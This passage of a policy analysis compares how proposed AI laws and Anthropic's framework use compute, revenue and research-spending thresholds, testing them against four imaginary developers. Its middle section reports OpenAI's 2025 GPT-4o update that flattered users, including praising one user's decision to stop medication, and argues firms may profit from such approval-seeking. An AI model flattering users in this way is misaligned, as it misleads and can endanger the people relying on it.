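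Unlike a threshold set in operations, the Kill Switch Act's $100m threshold allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, $100m buys 50 million hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations at a rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If the rental price halves, the same $100m buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms also make a training run of any given size more productive. Both changes let more capable models stay outside the law.

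A threshold set in computing operations becomes outdated only as algorithms improve, but somebody still has to lower it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the official in charge may raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill asks that official to consider efficiency gains, which are the main reason for lowering them. Anthropic's framework recommends a yearly review and accepts that a capability test may eventually have to supplement one based on training costs.

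Under a capability test, somebody must evaluate a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and a developer that runs the evaluation itself has a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Compute works better as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Regulators could then use capability tests to extend the law to smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

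### Four developers and who gets missed

Four imaginary developers show what these tests do in practice:

- The seller earns $20bn a year from chatbots. It is using an unreleased model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for its own research.
- The laboratory has rich backers, no products and no revenue. It spends $2bn a year on research and has also trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- The open developer spends $400m a year. It has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and lets anyone download it free of charge.
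- The chatbot company earns $600m a year from companion apps that use models trained with only 10²⁴ operations.

| | Seller's internal model | Laboratory | Open developer | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Disputable | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Not as a large developer | Not as a large developer | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois, California and New York | Yes | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | No |
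| EU AI Act | Probably not before release | Probably not before release | Yes, if available in Europe | Only if the Commission designates its model |
| Sanders's wealth fund bill | Yes, as a company | No | No | Yes |

How a law counts revenue can determine whether it covers the seller's internal model. Illinois counts the whole company's revenue, so a developer can't escape the law by keeping its most dangerous model away from customers. The developer must address risks from internal use in its safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. Anthropic's framework similarly calls for reports on internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. The Kill Switch Act is weaker here because it counts revenue from a particular system.

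The laboratory is the worst omission for anyone who accepts the technical diagnosis. Its model is as large as the seller's, and the lack of customers doesn't make the model easier to control. In some ways the laboratory is more worrying than the seller, because it can put all its computing power into research and has no product launches where outsiders would see its work. It would have full duties only under Anthropic's test, which a developer can also meet through research spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could spend $6bn in three years without becoming a "large" developer.

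Most of the American tests don't cover the open developer because it doesn't charge. This gap may matter soon, since OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to become about as capable as those behind the breach. Extending the Kill Switch Act to open models would not help much because a developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded, so a useful rule for open models has to apply before release.

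Some of these laws also omit government laboratories. Illinois defines a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. The omission is reasonable if the danger comes from companies chasing profit, but it makes little sense if the danger comes from the technology.

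The wealth fund bill covers different companies because it has a different purpose. Its test includes data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, according to the U.S. Senate bill's summary. A company that rents out servers and has never trained a model could lose half its shares to the fund, while the laboratory with the dangerous model would keep all its shares. That isn't a mistake if the aim is to share the gains from AI, but it would be if Congress expected the bill to keep dangerous models under public control.

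### Harms that pay

The chatbot company avoids every American test that depends on compute. Small models can still cause harm, because some harms depend on how a company makes money and not on how capable its models are.

Flattery is the best-documented example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything, including terrible business ideas and one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

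OpenAI explained the causes the following month. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened another one that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The automated tests looked good, a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the update, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

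Both diagnoses partly explain why OpenAI's model flattered users. OpenAI wanted a helpful model and got one that sought approval, a small example of the gap between what developers reward and what they intend, which worries MIRI. But users' approval is also worth money. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. If flattery persuades an extra 1% of them to stay for a year, the company gains $24m in revenue. A developer could therefore fix the engineering fault and still have a financial reason to keep some of the flattery.

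OpenAI reversed its update because the flattery was obvious. A milder version might have pleased customers, raised no complaints and stayed in place. Better evaluations would help a company that wanted to find the problem, but a company that profits from flattery may prefer not to find it.

A stricter compute threshold would not solve the problem of companion apps that flatter their users. Training a model to agree with people doesn't take 10²⁶ operations, so these apps can use models far below any of the thresholds. Tests for dangerous capabilities would miss these models too, because a model can flatter people without being good at hacking or biology.

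Even a law that covers the developer may not cover the harm. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 100,000 comes to serious harm after it encourages a delusion. Those 1,000 people are harmed separately, so no single incident comes near the threshold. The definition also lists the dangers it covers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and flattery is not among them.

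The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models goes further by treating harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the code's safety chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk, so it probably still wouldn't cover the chatbot company.

Laws about products fit this harm better. California's SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state, with no minimum for compute or revenue. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also covers the companies that have the most to gain from flattering users, though it doesn't ban flattery.

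If Congress saw only the technical danger, it might override state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots while writing national rules for frontier models. The June draft would have left those laws in force, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. That was the right choice, because a rule about bioweapons or escaped agents would not replace them.

### The case for revenue tests

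Revenue tests have several advantages. They spare small companies the cost of compliance, and CNHI describes Illinois's $500m threshold as tailored to cover only the largest ones. Revenue is also easy to check, because listed companies publish audited accounts and private ones file tax returns, whereas only the developer may know how much compute a model took. Finally, revenue gives a rough indication of how many people a fault could affect, since a fault in a chatbot with 100 million users can hurt more people than the same fault in one with a thousand.

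For now, a revenue test also covers most of the right companies. The leading American developers sell their models and have revenues far above $500m. A legislator wanting to regulate those companies quickly could reasonably choose a test that nobody would dispute.

As with licensing, however, the argument about small companies is weak when a law already has a high compute threshold. At $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140m, far more than a safety report. If computing became ten times cheaper, more small companies could afford such a run, but their models would be as powerful as those the law was written to control.

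Revenue is also harder to verify when a law's threshold depends on how much a particular system earned. If a $20 subscription includes three models, somebody has to divide the $20 among them. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to favor a split that keeps its model below it. Using company-wide revenue, as Illinois does, avoids this problem.

A revenue test based on the previous calendar year also lags behind a developer's growth. If a developer launches its first product in January and earns $3bn by December, the test counts none of that revenue until the next January. The FRONTIER Act reduces the delay by recalculating a three-year total every month.

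A test based on research spending would achieve most of what lawmakers want from a revenue test. Small companies can't spend $1bn a year, and accountants can check the figure, though companies may argue about which costs to count. Unlike revenue, research spending rises when a developer starts building something large, which may be years before the developer has anything to sell. The test would still miss the open developer, whose $400m budget is well below Anthropic's threshold.

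### What an either/or test would catch

Most of these laws join their tests with "and", so a developer is exempt if it fails any one test. Joining them with "or" would cover more developers. Suppose a law applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or earned more than $500m a year from AI. It would cover all four imaginary developers: the laboratory and the open developer through compute, the chatbot company through revenue, and the seller through both.

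Anthropic's framework applies to developers that pass a compute test and also a test of either revenue or research spending. It therefore covers the laboratory but not the chatbot company, whose models are too small to pass the compute test, whatever its revenue.

A law that covers developers who meet either threshold would be clumsy if it gave them all the same duties. The chatbot company would waste money testing whether its small models could help someone make bioweapons, and asking the laboratory about customer retention would be pointless. The law could instead base a developer's duties on which thresholds it meets. Developers that train a very large model would have to test it securely, control its internal use and report incidents, even if they sold nothing. Those that earn a lot from chatbots would have to test for flattery and other harms to users, whatever the size of the model.

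Legislators could write these as two separate laws, which might be easier to pass. They would need to make sure neither law prevented the other from working, as a broad federal override of state chatbot rules could.

Some developers would still not be covered. A companion app with $30m in revenue and a small model would fall below both thresholds, so a product law like California's would have to cover it. A specialised biology model might be dangerous even if it was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and so might a general model built with next year's algorithms. A regulator would need the power to cover such models based on what they can do, and to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it.
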